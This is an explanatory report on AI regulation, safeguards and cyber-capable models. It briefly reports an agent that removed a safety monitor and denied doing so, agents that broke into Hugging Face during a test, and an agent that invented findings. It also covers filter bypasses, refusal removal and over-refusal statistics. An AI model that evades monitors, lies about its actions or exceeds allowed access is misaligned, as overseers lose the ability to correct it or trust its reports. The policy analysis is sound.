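| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Above 10^26 operations and $50 million in revenue, but below $1 billion in AI spending | Frontier developer, the lowest tier |
| June 2026 executive order | None of these figures decides it | Depends on the model's cyber ability |

The federal bill would be the most lenient of the mandatory regimes for this company and would displace the stricter state ones. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of the bill's preemption clause. The company would therefore no longer be legally required to publish a safety framework or, in Illinois, to hire an independent auditor. If it had instead spent the $700 million in the past year alone, and at least $300 million in the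 two years before, it would be a large frontier developer under the bill, which would impose both duties at the federal level.

A company with $60 billion in revenue whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations has no duties under any of the three state laws or the bill, because the money tests apply only to companies that have passed the compute threshold. It would still have to comply with the EU's rules.

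### Why compute is becoming a weaker guide

Training compute was a fairly good guide to a model's ability while developers improved their models mainly by adding parameters and data. The European Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy", and several techniques now make a model more capable without adding much to its training compute.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. A model with 20 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations to train, well below the EU's systemic-risk line, even if it learned much of what it can do from a model far above that line. The EU counts the computation used to generate private training data, but not the computation used to train the larger model. If a larger model with 400 billion active parameters generated all 15 trillion tokens, that alone would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations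 and put the small model over the line. If it generated only one trillion of them, the total would stay far below the line.

The original New York State Senate bill counted any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself. The version that became law limited this to distilled models with a compute cost above $5 million. The 2026 amendment removed the clause, and the California and Illinois definitions contain nothing similar.

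Compute used for reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for correct answers, counts towards the total. But a modest amount can improve a model's programming or mathematics far more than the same amount used for ordinary pre-training, so two models with equal totals can differ greatly in ability. The rule of thumb also underestimates the compute used for reinforcement learning, because the model writes many trial answers that never appear among its training tokens.

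None of the compute definitions includes the computation a model uses to answer questions after training. Suppose a model solves a programming problem in 10% of attempts, and a computer can check each answer. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct solution is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The extra attempts greatly increase the chance of solving the problem without changing the model's legal status. The real gain is smaller because attempts by the same model are rarely fully independent.

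A fixed compute threshold also covers more models as chips get cheaper. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The EU's threshold is lower, at 10^25, and *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass it. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany had pushed for a higher figure to spare their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) describes an internal Commission note that listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, but by April the Commission had not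 committed to a change.

Raising the threshold would remove ordinary models from the rules but still leave out small, capable ones. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness because it would let the Commerce Department raise its thresholds but never lower them. In California, a state department will review SB 53's definitions every year from January 2027, but it can only make recommendations. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it ignored smaller models, but SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, also leaves them out. According to SB 53, models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

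The EU's ability test has its own flaw, a standard that rises whenever the most advanced models improve. "High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities of these models, so a model that could help a novice make a pathogen might leave the systemic-risk category when better models appear, even though it is just as useful to the novice as before.

### Why legislators still use it

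Compute has a practical advantage over ability tests because a developer knows how much it will use before the model exists. It can hire staff, plan its tests and notify a regulator while it is still reserving chips. Ability can be measured only once there is a model to test, and the score depends on the prompts, the tools and the testers' effort, so a developer that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to put less effort into testing. Compute is also easy to estimate, and an inspector with access to the chip records can check it.

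California's law lists similar considerations for its annual review, including whether developers can know their status before training and whether outsiders can verify it. A small company can usually tell quickly that it is far below 10^26 operations, whereas a test of models' abilities would require thousands of harmless companies to prove that they are harmless. Compute therefore works well as a first screen, as long as someone can add dangerous models that fall below the threshold. The EU has given its Commission that power, but the American states have not given it to anyone.

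Whatever measure a law uses, one remaining question is whether it covers a model that stays inside the company. The American laws define a developer as a company that trains a frontier model, so a company becomes a developer when training starts. The EU exempts only some internal use, and Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that an unreleased model is exempt.

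### Open-weight models

The AI Act partly exempts some open-weight models. Their developers do not have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the models, and developers outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. All of these developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because published weights do not show what data a model was trained on or whether its developer respected copyright.

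To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights, architecture and information on its use, and charge nothing for the model. The licence must let anyone use, alter and distribute the model. It cannot ban commercial use or require large companies to get a separate licence, but it can include reasonable safety restrictions. Models with systemic risk do not qualify even if they meet these conditions. This would rule out the model in the calculation above, at 7.2 × 10^25 operations, so the exemption does little for the most capable open models.

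This limit makes sense because a downloaded copy has none of the filters, account checks and logs of a hosted service. A user can also train away its refusals with a small set of examples and a few rented chips, so the only safeguard left is whatever the developer kept out of the model.

The rules also don't easily cover someone who removes a model's refusals. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who alters another company's model normally takes on a developer's responsibilities only after using more than a third of the original training compute. For the model above, that is 2.4 × 10^25 operations. Kerr-Shaw, Simon and colleagues, in *EU’s General-Purpose AI Obligations Are Now in Force, With New Guidance*, expect that companies will rarely reach that share, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of it. The one-third threshold is only a guide. The underlying test is whether the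 change significantly affects the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk, and the Commission could argue that removing every refusal does. In California, a person becomes a frontier developer only by using the full 10^26 operations, which excludes nearly everyone who modifies a model.

It is also unclear how far the original developer should be responsible for altered copies of a model. An amendment proposed in the Illinois General Assembly would not count the original developer as the developer of versions made by unaffiliated people, but the text the state Senate passed does not contain this clause.

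Openness still has large benefits. Researchers can examine the weights, repeat each other's experiments on exactly the same model and study how its safeguards fail. A company selling access can prevent this work or make it impractical. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone. Businesses that can switch to a free model depend less on a few large developers, which limits what those developers can charge. But these benefits don't require every model to be open. An open model somewhat behind the best is enough for the hospital and for much of the research, though competition suffers more if open models fall far behind.

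The main argument against publishing a model is that it can't be undone. The developer of an open model can publish a safer version, but anyone who wants the old one can keep it. How much this matters depends on the model's marginal risk.

By late 2026, the strongest open models came from Chinese companies and trailed the leading closed models by months. A safeguard on a closed service therefore gives the public only a temporary advantage. If a closed model acquires a dangerous ability in January and an open model has it by the summer, the safeguard gives hospitals time to prepare or software companies time to fix flaws in their products, which helps only if they use it. An American restriction on publishing weights would lengthen that time only if Chinese developers also withheld theirs. Crowell & Moring read the state laws as applying to any developer whose models are accessible to users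 in the state, which would include Chinese developers. But a fine would be hard to collect from a company with no American assets, and even if paid, it would not retrieve the weights.

The main federal proposal of 2026, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would regulate the publication of model weights without banning it. The bill lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change in how a developer offers its model that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that first sells access and later publishes the weights would have to issue a second transparency report. Neither the bill nor the definitions in the three state laws exempt open models above 10^26 operations. Requiring a new assessment seems a sensible minimum, because an earlier assessment that relied on filters and account checks is no longer valid when those disappear.

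The state laws also take a cautious approach to marginal risk. They exclude harm from information only if it is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a free online model gives the same one. The FRONTIER Act repeats that exclusion, but it also limits the weapons part of its definition to "assistance that is not publicly available". A developer could argue that help from a downloadable model is publicly available. If that argument succeeded, each open release would reduce the risks that competitors have to assess.

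## Refusals, filters and monitoring inside the service

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can use several safeguards. It can write rules for the model's behaviour, train the model to follow them, and filter what users send and what the model produces. It can also check who opens an account, review its activity over weeks, and close it. These safeguards use different information, so they fail in different ways.

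| Safeguard | Information it uses | What that information leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour rules and training to refuse | The conversation and the deployer's instructions | Whether the user is telling the truth |
| Filter on requests | The request, often with the earlier conversation | How the model would answer |
| Filter on answers | The text the model writes | What the user will do with it |
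| Account check | A name, an employer, a means of payment | What the customer intends, and who uses the customer's product |
| Usage review | Weeks of requests from one account | The same person's activity on other accounts or other models |
| Suspension | Findings from the other safeguards | Whether the person comes back under another name |

### Written rules of behaviour

OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec. In October 2026 it reorganised them around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

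OpenAI's Model Spec uses a chain of command to settle conflicts between instructions. OpenAI sets the boundaries, deployers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The Spec has a few firm limits at the top. Below them are principles that a user can explicitly override and weak defaults that give way when the context suggests something else. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the old and new versions and finds the firmest prohibitions unchanged and the hierarchy much the same.

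If a user tells the model to send an angry email, the new Spec says the model may point out that the user could regret it, but should not treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends this restraint more generally, arguing that if models chose which instructions to obey based on what is good for society, OpenAI would be settling moral questions for everyone who uses them.

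Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude, which is about 23,000 words long, relies more on character and judgment. It absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, and otherwise leaves Claude to weigh costs and benefits. Claude should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best single response to all of them. It should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would do harm, and answer others even if most senders have bad intentions. This approach suits the case of the hospital's file server, where a hired tester and an intruder send identical questions and must get the same answer.

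Fixed rules are easier for outsiders to check than judgment is, but they cope less well with unforeseen cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. Publishing rules also doesn't ensure that a model follows them. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

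### Training a model to refuse

Post-training makes the model very likely to follow these rules, but the model still refuses some legitimate requests and answers some harmful ones. Developers report the rates of both errors in system cards, the technical documents that accompany a new model.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a small group in April 2026, wrongly refused 0.06% of benign test requests, against 0.71% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. But it responded safely to only 97.84% of requests that broke the rules, against 99.27% for Opus 4.6. Nearly all of that gap came from questions about illegal and controlled substances. Mythos Preview failed on more than a quarter of these, which would not show up under a law that set a target only for the overall average.

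In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported very few refusals of benign requests but some worse responses to users who discussed suicide. It largely addressed the worse responses by changing the system prompt, the instructions that its own app, claude.ai, adds to every conversation. In the card for the next version, 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models, and that the app's instructions again helped. Deployers that use the model through an API don't automatically get those instructions, so the furniture shop's assistant could behave worse than the same model on claude.ai. A test result therefore means little unless the developer states which product it tested. Anthropic also chose the test requests itself, so the rates may differ in ordinary use.

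### Filters on requests and answers

A classifier is a smaller AI model that sorts text into categories, here allowed and blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff write rules about what to block, produce training examples from the rules, and train the classifier on those examples. When the classifier flags a request, the system sends it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5. The company deliberately sets the classifier to also block some requests that are very likely harmless.

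Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, because its tests suggested that the model could significantly help someone make a biological weapon. The company says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, whereas the broad filter in effect delayed it only for biology users. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of such interruptions.

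In August Anthropic rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports the same 85% reduction, but only for benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. It also reports that the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's coding product intervene about 60% less often per session. Part of that drop came from Anthropic's decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities, so the figure doesn't measure how much more accurate the filter became. None of these figures measures what share of the blocks were correct.

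Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that made some answers worse without telling the user. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, puts the safeguard's use at 0.03% of queries and 0.1% of organisations, but objects that many more customers will now suspect sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looks odd. This seems right, and users also cannot report a hidden safeguard's mistakes as they can those of a visible block.

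*AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared filters from several companies on five public sets of test prompts. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful requests that a filter flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Meta's Llama Guard 3 averaged 75% and took 0.8 seconds per request. OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter safeguard model averaged 91% and took 8 seconds at its lowest reasoning setting. At the highest setting it took 63 seconds and scored only 83%. Another filter, WildGuard, scored 93% on one set and 58% on another, so a good result on one test is weak evidence of how a filter will do on the next. The researchers work for the bank Capital One and were also testing their own filter, which did about as well as the best.

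Determined users have bypassed filters. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its testers had done so on every system they tried. One recent model took them more than seven hours, compared with about ten minutes for an earlier one. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier stopped one known bypass in over 99% of cases. That figure applies only to the bypass Anthropic built the classifier to stop.

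### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly stops 0.5% of the rest. It therefore blocks 950 malicious requests and misses 50. It also blocks 0.5% of 9,999,000 legitimate requests, or about 50,000. The share of its blocks that are right is

950 ÷ (950 + 49,995) ≈ 1.9%

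More than 98 of every 100 people the filter stops have done nothing wrong, even though it makes few mistakes on either legitimate or harmful requests. Legitimate requests are so much more common that a small error rate among them leads to far more wrongly blocked requests than correctly blocked ones.

| Share of legitimate requests wrongly stopped | Legitimate requests blocked | Malicious requests blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
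|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 50,000 | 950 | 1.9% |
| 0.05% | about 5,000 | 950 | 16% |
| 0.005% | about 500 | 950 | 66% |

The error rates in the upper rows are realistic. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that an experimental classifier raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and a year later it reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for a newer design.

Benchmark scores can hide the problem because test sets usually contain a much larger share of harmful prompts than real traffic. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the filter with the 0.5% error rate would have an F1 score of about 97%. On the 10 million requests above, its F1 score would be less than 4%.

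A filter can be worth using even if most of its blocks are mistaken. If the 950 requests include serious attempts to make a pathogen, stopping them easily justifies 50,000 interruptions, but if they are requests for spam, the filter does more harm than good. A developer can also raise the share of correct blocks by applying a filter only where misuse is more common. In a category where one request in 100 is malicious, about 66% of the same filter's blocks would be correct.

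This matters for any law that penalises only missed harms. Suppose a law fines a developer $1 million for every malicious request that gets through. If the developer makes its filter stricter, so that it catches 99% of malicious requests but wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate ones, it avoids 40 fines, worth $40 million. It also blocks about 450,000 more legitimate requests without penalty, or about 11,000 for each extra malicious request it stops. If each false block costs a user $10 in lost time, stopping each extra malicious request costs users about $112,000. Most people would accept that cost to prevent a biological attack but not to stop one phishing email, yet the fine gives the developer the same reason to tighten the filter in both cases.

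Commercial pressure discourages excessive blocking, as Perla's account suggests, because customers can move to a competitor. This pressure protects businesses with large budgets better than students on free accounts, and it weakens when every competitor faces the same fines. Legislators can reduce the incentive to block too much by requiring developers to measure and publish false blocks alongside missed harms, and by setting penalties according to the severity of the harm.

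### Accounts, usage review and suspension

Because a single flag is poor evidence, developers also look at who is asking and what else the account has done. Knowing who is asking helps most when it is a known organisation with something to lose. Anthropic uses this to offer one model with two levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the less restricted Claude Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). But identity is easy to fake on a large scale, and Anthropic says that companies trying to copy its models' abilities often use thousands of fake accounts.

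Reviewing an account over time provides much stronger evidence of misuse than reviewing one request. Suppose an innocent user sends 200 requests a month and the filter wrongly flags 0.5% of them at random. The user has a 63% chance of at least one false flag that month, but only about a one in ten million chance of ten or more. Ten flags would be a strong sign of misuse if false flags were random, but they aren't. A toxicologist may get ten in a morning because ordinary toxicology resembles what the filter is designed to detect. A rule that only counts flags would mostly find people with unusual jobs, so someone has to read the requests, or ask the customer about them, before acting.

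A developer must keep records to review usage, which many businesses dislike because their requests contain trade secrets or patient data. After customer feedback on data retention, Anthropic announced an arrangement alongside Fable 5.1 in which the customer stores the records on its own cloud systems and, by default, does any human review itself. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no data retention. Review by the customer should work against a dishonest employee, but it gives much weaker protection if the customer itself is the wrongdoer.

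Suspension stops misuse through an account, but the person can open another one or switch to an open-weight model. Suspension also cuts off every legitimate use of the account. If a developer suspends the furniture shop because one visitor asked its assistant about explosives, thousands of other customers lose support. A developer can limit the damage by warning the deployer first, blocking only the visitor if the deployer can identify them, and having a human review appeals. Immediate suspension is easier to justify when the suspected harm is severe and the evidence comes from more than one flag.

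### What no filter can guarantee

Better engineering can reduce both kinds of error, but for some rules it can't eliminate them. Amer, Kinczel and Long proved this for a simplified model of a filter in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (November 2026). They treat a policy as a set of forbidden outputs and a guard as a program that blocks or passes each output. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can correctly determine, in finite time, whether the policy forbids any given output. When the language model can produce any finite text, a perfect guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

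In one direction of the proof, an algorithm that decides the policy can itself serve as the guard. In the other direction, suppose a developer has a perfect guard. To decide whether the policy forbids a given text, the developer can search for a prompt that makes the model produce that text, then check whether the guard blocks it. The search always ends because the model can produce every text, so the search and the guard together decide the policy. For an undecidable policy, every guard must also make infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, a programmer could correct them with a list and get a perfect guard.

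A computer can enforce a ban on particular phrases by searching the text for them, but no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it would ever delete a user's files. Someone could write a program that runs a long calculation and deletes the files only if the calculation finishes. To judge all such programs correctly, a filter would have to determine whether any given calculation finishes. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can solve this problem, known as the halting problem.

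The theorem counts possible texts and doesn't measure how often mistakes occur, so it does not show that filters work badly. For any realistic pattern of use, there is a guard that blocks everything forbidden and almost nothing else. Real models also stop at some maximum length, which makes the number of possible outputs finite. A perfect guard therefore exists in principle, though the proof gives no practical way to build it. The theorem also covers only an imaginary recipient who carries out every instruction exactly, with unlimited time and memory, so it does not establish whether a text will persuade or help a human reader.

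It still allows exact control of actions. A monitor that observes everything a program tries to do, and can block any step, can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions. The furniture shop's payment system can reject any refund above $200, so the shop does not need to predict from the assistant's text whether it will pay out too much. But this fails when the harm is in the content of a permitted action. If the assistant may send emails, the monitor still has to judge the content of each one.

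### Prescribing a filter, a target or a process

If a law requires a particular filter, an inspector can easily check that it is present, and a small company knows exactly what to install. This approach works well for limits on an agent's actions, such as a cap on payments, but requirements for specific text filters soon become outdated. Anthropic replaced its biology classifier within two months of launch. A statute that specified the old one would have kept it in use, and it would have blocked tens of thousands of harmless questions for every 10 million if its error rate resembled the example above.

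A performance target lets the company choose its method. Amer and colleagues recommend writing these targets as tolerated error rates for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary. The law would have to cap both missed harms and false blocks, since a filter could avoid every missed harm by blocking all requests. False blocks are fairly easy to measure, because an auditor can take 1,000 random blocked requests and have experts judge them. Missed harms are much harder to count. In the example, nobody knows which 50 of the roughly 10 million requests that got through were malicious. A regulator therefore has to rely on test prompts, and developers can tune their filters to a test they know. The regulator would need to change the prompts often, keep some of them secret, and report results by type of harm so that an average doesn't hide poor results for one type.

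A duty to follow a reasonable process is the most flexible option. The law would require a developer to write down its rules, test its safeguards before release, monitor them, and correct them when they fail. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models already requires signatories to provide a specification of how the model should behave. But a company can keep thorough records of a safeguard that works poorly, and a court may not decide what was reasonable until years after the harm.

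For most text filters, a process duty with mandatory reporting of both kinds of error seems the best of these choices, because nobody yet knows the right error rate well enough to set it in law. The duty should also require a way for users to challenge a block and a named person with the authority to change the filter. For the most dangerous subjects, a regulator could also set a minimum catch rate on secret tests and accept more false blocks, provided that legitimate researchers have another way to get access to the model.

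## Coding models that can find and exploit security flaws

A programmer who repairs a security flaw and a criminal who exploits it begin with the same work. Both read the code, look for a place where it mishandles input, and write a test to confirm the flaw. The programmer needs the test too, because maintainers tend to ignore reports they can't reproduce. After that, the programmer changes the code, while the criminal uses the test to attack someone else's computer.

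Coding agents make the steps that attackers and defenders share much cheaper. An agent can read a program, run it, see where it fails and keep trying all night, with many copies working at once. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, reported that the automated systems in its AI Cyber Challenge had found 54 flaws planted in real software and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. VibeCodeHQ's *Anthropic Just Launched Project Glasswing With Claude Mythos* gives a second-hand figure of about $1,000 per exploit for a 2026 model. At that price a small clinic becomes worth attacking, whereas a specialist's fee would once have exceeded anything an attacker could extort from it. Defenders' costs fall too, but they have to repair every serious flaw and persuade users to install the repairs, while an attacker needs only one flaw that is still open.

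### Evidence of misuse

Most of the public evidence comes from developers' reports on accounts they have closed. Anthropic's August 2025 threat report described a criminal who used the company's coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed a larger operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used the same agent against about 30 targets and succeeded against a few. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work, though it sometimes invented findings. The operators had told it that they worked for a security firm and were running defensive tests.

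Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces they could use to check its account. OpenAI's October 2025 report was less dramatic, since the groups OpenAI caught were mostly doing familiar things faster. Developers can report only the misuse they detect on their own models, so these reports can't show how common misuse is. Attacks can also happen without a criminal behind them. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test.

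Two events in autumn 2026 attracted more attention. The first concerned RSA, an encryption method that depends on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into two primes. Since 2020, the largest such number publicly factored had been 829 bits long. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the company's agent Devin on September 3, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude sixteen days later. The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics chips and ran it on idle machines.

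Factoring an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much computation as factoring an 829-bit one, by the usual formula for the best public method, and a 1,024-bit number takes about thirty times as much as an 896-bit one. Weis said that many organisations with large fleets of these chips could now break 1,024-bit keys. Websites generally use keys of at least 2,048 bits, which by the same formula take about a billion times as much computation to break as 1,024-bit keys, so the danger is mainly to old equipment that nobody has updated.

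The second event was the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October, which the FBI blamed on North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). Futurism reported that Binance's investigation found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), security executive Ori Segal disputed the importance of AI, arguing that the tool belonged to Binance and the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, stricter refusals in public models would not have prevented the theft, though tighter limits on what Binance's own tool could do might have.

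### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Because Mythos is a general-purpose model, Anthropic could not sell its programming skill without also selling this ability, unless it added safeguards. Instead, it started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to the model to check their own software.

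By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the new organisations were based in 15 countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access.

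A week later the Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards. Fable's filters passed cybersecurity requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic said fewer than 5% of sessions triggered any of Fable's filters. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal bypass, a trick that defeats the filter for almost any request, and found none. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic doubts it can prevent every such bypass and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch.

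Restricting one model does not limit access to cyberattack skills for long. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a test of these skills on which Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% and Opus 5.5, a cheaper model for everyday work, scored 67.6% without its safeguards. Anthropic now applies its access rules to Opus and the smaller Sonnet as well.

### How a security firm gets trusted access

Trusted access gives vetted users abilities that a developer blocks for the general public. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for Claude has three levels. An administrator at a security firm applies once for the whole firm. Someone without an employer's backing, such as a volunteer who maintains open-source software, can apply only for the lowest level.

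Anthropic asks for the firm's legal name, address and registration number, and may ask the applicant for photo identification and a live selfie. A contractor, Persona, holds the images, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. For the lowest level, Defense Access, the firm must also describe its work and attest to basic login security. The tester needs the second level, Red Team Access, to write working exploits. An established firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or public credit for a recently discovered flaw. A smaller firm without either must have been in business for at least a year, advertise its services, employ at least two certified testers, and supply a recent contract, report or client reference. It must also attest to stricter controls, including background checks.

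Defense Access lifts blocks on work such as analysing malicious software, responding to break-ins and confirming reported flaws. Red Team Access adds authorised intrusion tests and exploit development for up to 75 people. The third level, Specialized Access, is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews applications for it with the US government. All levels prohibit extortion and mass destruction of data, and the biology safeguards stay in place. Approval covers only the firm's own systems, so the tester needs a second approval to work for the hospital. The hospital may then receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed.

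Anthropic keeps records of requests and answers, for 30 days by default on its Mythos-class models, and its staff can review what the automated monitors flag. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees a breach of its policies, and it can remove a firm for serving clients without the second approval. If a firm adds more people than its limit allows, all of them lose access until the firm is back within the limit. A rejected firm can reapply after seven days.

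These checks establish that the firm exists and does security work, but not that the hospital agreed to a particular test. A dishonest employee could still attack someone else, but usually under a known name and with a record of every request, which should deter people with a career to lose. The checks would be less effective against a government that can set up a real company and wait a year.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes compared

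OpenAI began *Trusted Access for Cyber* in February 2026 and now runs it under the name Daybreak. The program relaxes refusals on some of OpenAI's ordinary models and also offers separate models for security work, whereas Anthropic adjusts the safeguards around its existing models.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Without approval | Fable 5.2, with many security requests going to an older model | GPT-6.2 Astra and others with standard safeguards |
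| Lowest level | Defense Access, which includes Mythos 5.2 | Daybreak Blue, with fewer refusals on some models but not on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Higher levels | Red Team Access and Specialized Access | Daybreak Red, with a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Individuals | Lowest level only, with photo identification | Lowest level only, with an identity check and a hardware security key |
| Work for clients | A second approval | A separate partner programme |

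Anthropic's access levels differ mainly in the tasks they permit, while OpenAI's also differ in the models they make available. A volunteer can therefore use Anthropic's strongest model to confirm a flaw, but can use OpenAI's only with the standard safeguards. Approved users must switch on Daybreak before OpenAI relaxes any refusals, so the standard safeguards still apply to their routine work. OpenAI's separate models need separate testing, and it gave an earlier one, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to American and British government institutes to test.

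### Who is left out and who decides

The argument for restricting these models is that defenders can repair flaws before attackers get a comparable model. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, found this persuasive in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), accepting that the software industry needed time to prepare. The restriction was fairly brief, and by October a verified individual with a paid subscription could apply to use a Mythos model for defensive work.

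Six months is still a long time for a business whose competitors already have the tool. The first Glasswing partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, and their smaller rivals had to wait. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. A new firm with one certified tester can't get Red Team Access through the route for small firms, however good that tester is.

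Foreign researchers face other obstacles. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists a country's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel access among the grounds for refusal. It also treats firms that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police more cautiously. OpenAI says Daybreak is not available in every region. These are reasonable precautions against espionage, but people all over the world run the same software, so a flaw that an excluded researcher would have reported stays open everywhere, including in American hospitals. Identity checks also exclude open-source volunteers who work under pseudonyms and don't want to give a company their passport.

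Developers can help some of these people without giving them the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run Mythos in the background and return only a finding or a suggested repair. The user cannot ask for an exploit. This suits a clinic with no security staff, which needs the repair and would have little use for the model. The approach is weaker for open-source code, because an attacker can upload a copy as easily as the maintainer can, and a precise description of a flaw is useful to both.

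Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares these checks to the know-your-customer rules under which banks verify who holds an account. The comparison is good, but banks follow a statute and answer to a regulator, while Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own criteria and judge their own mistakes. When OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, it removed access from the affected individuals and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. Written reasons for a refusal and an appeal to someone outside the company would be inexpensive improvements.

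### The government's part in choosing partners

Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order behind the classified benchmark of cyber ability, also brings the government into the decision. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary scheme. A developer can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its other partners get it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order also directs the cybersecurity agency CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get defensive tools, including these models where appropriate.

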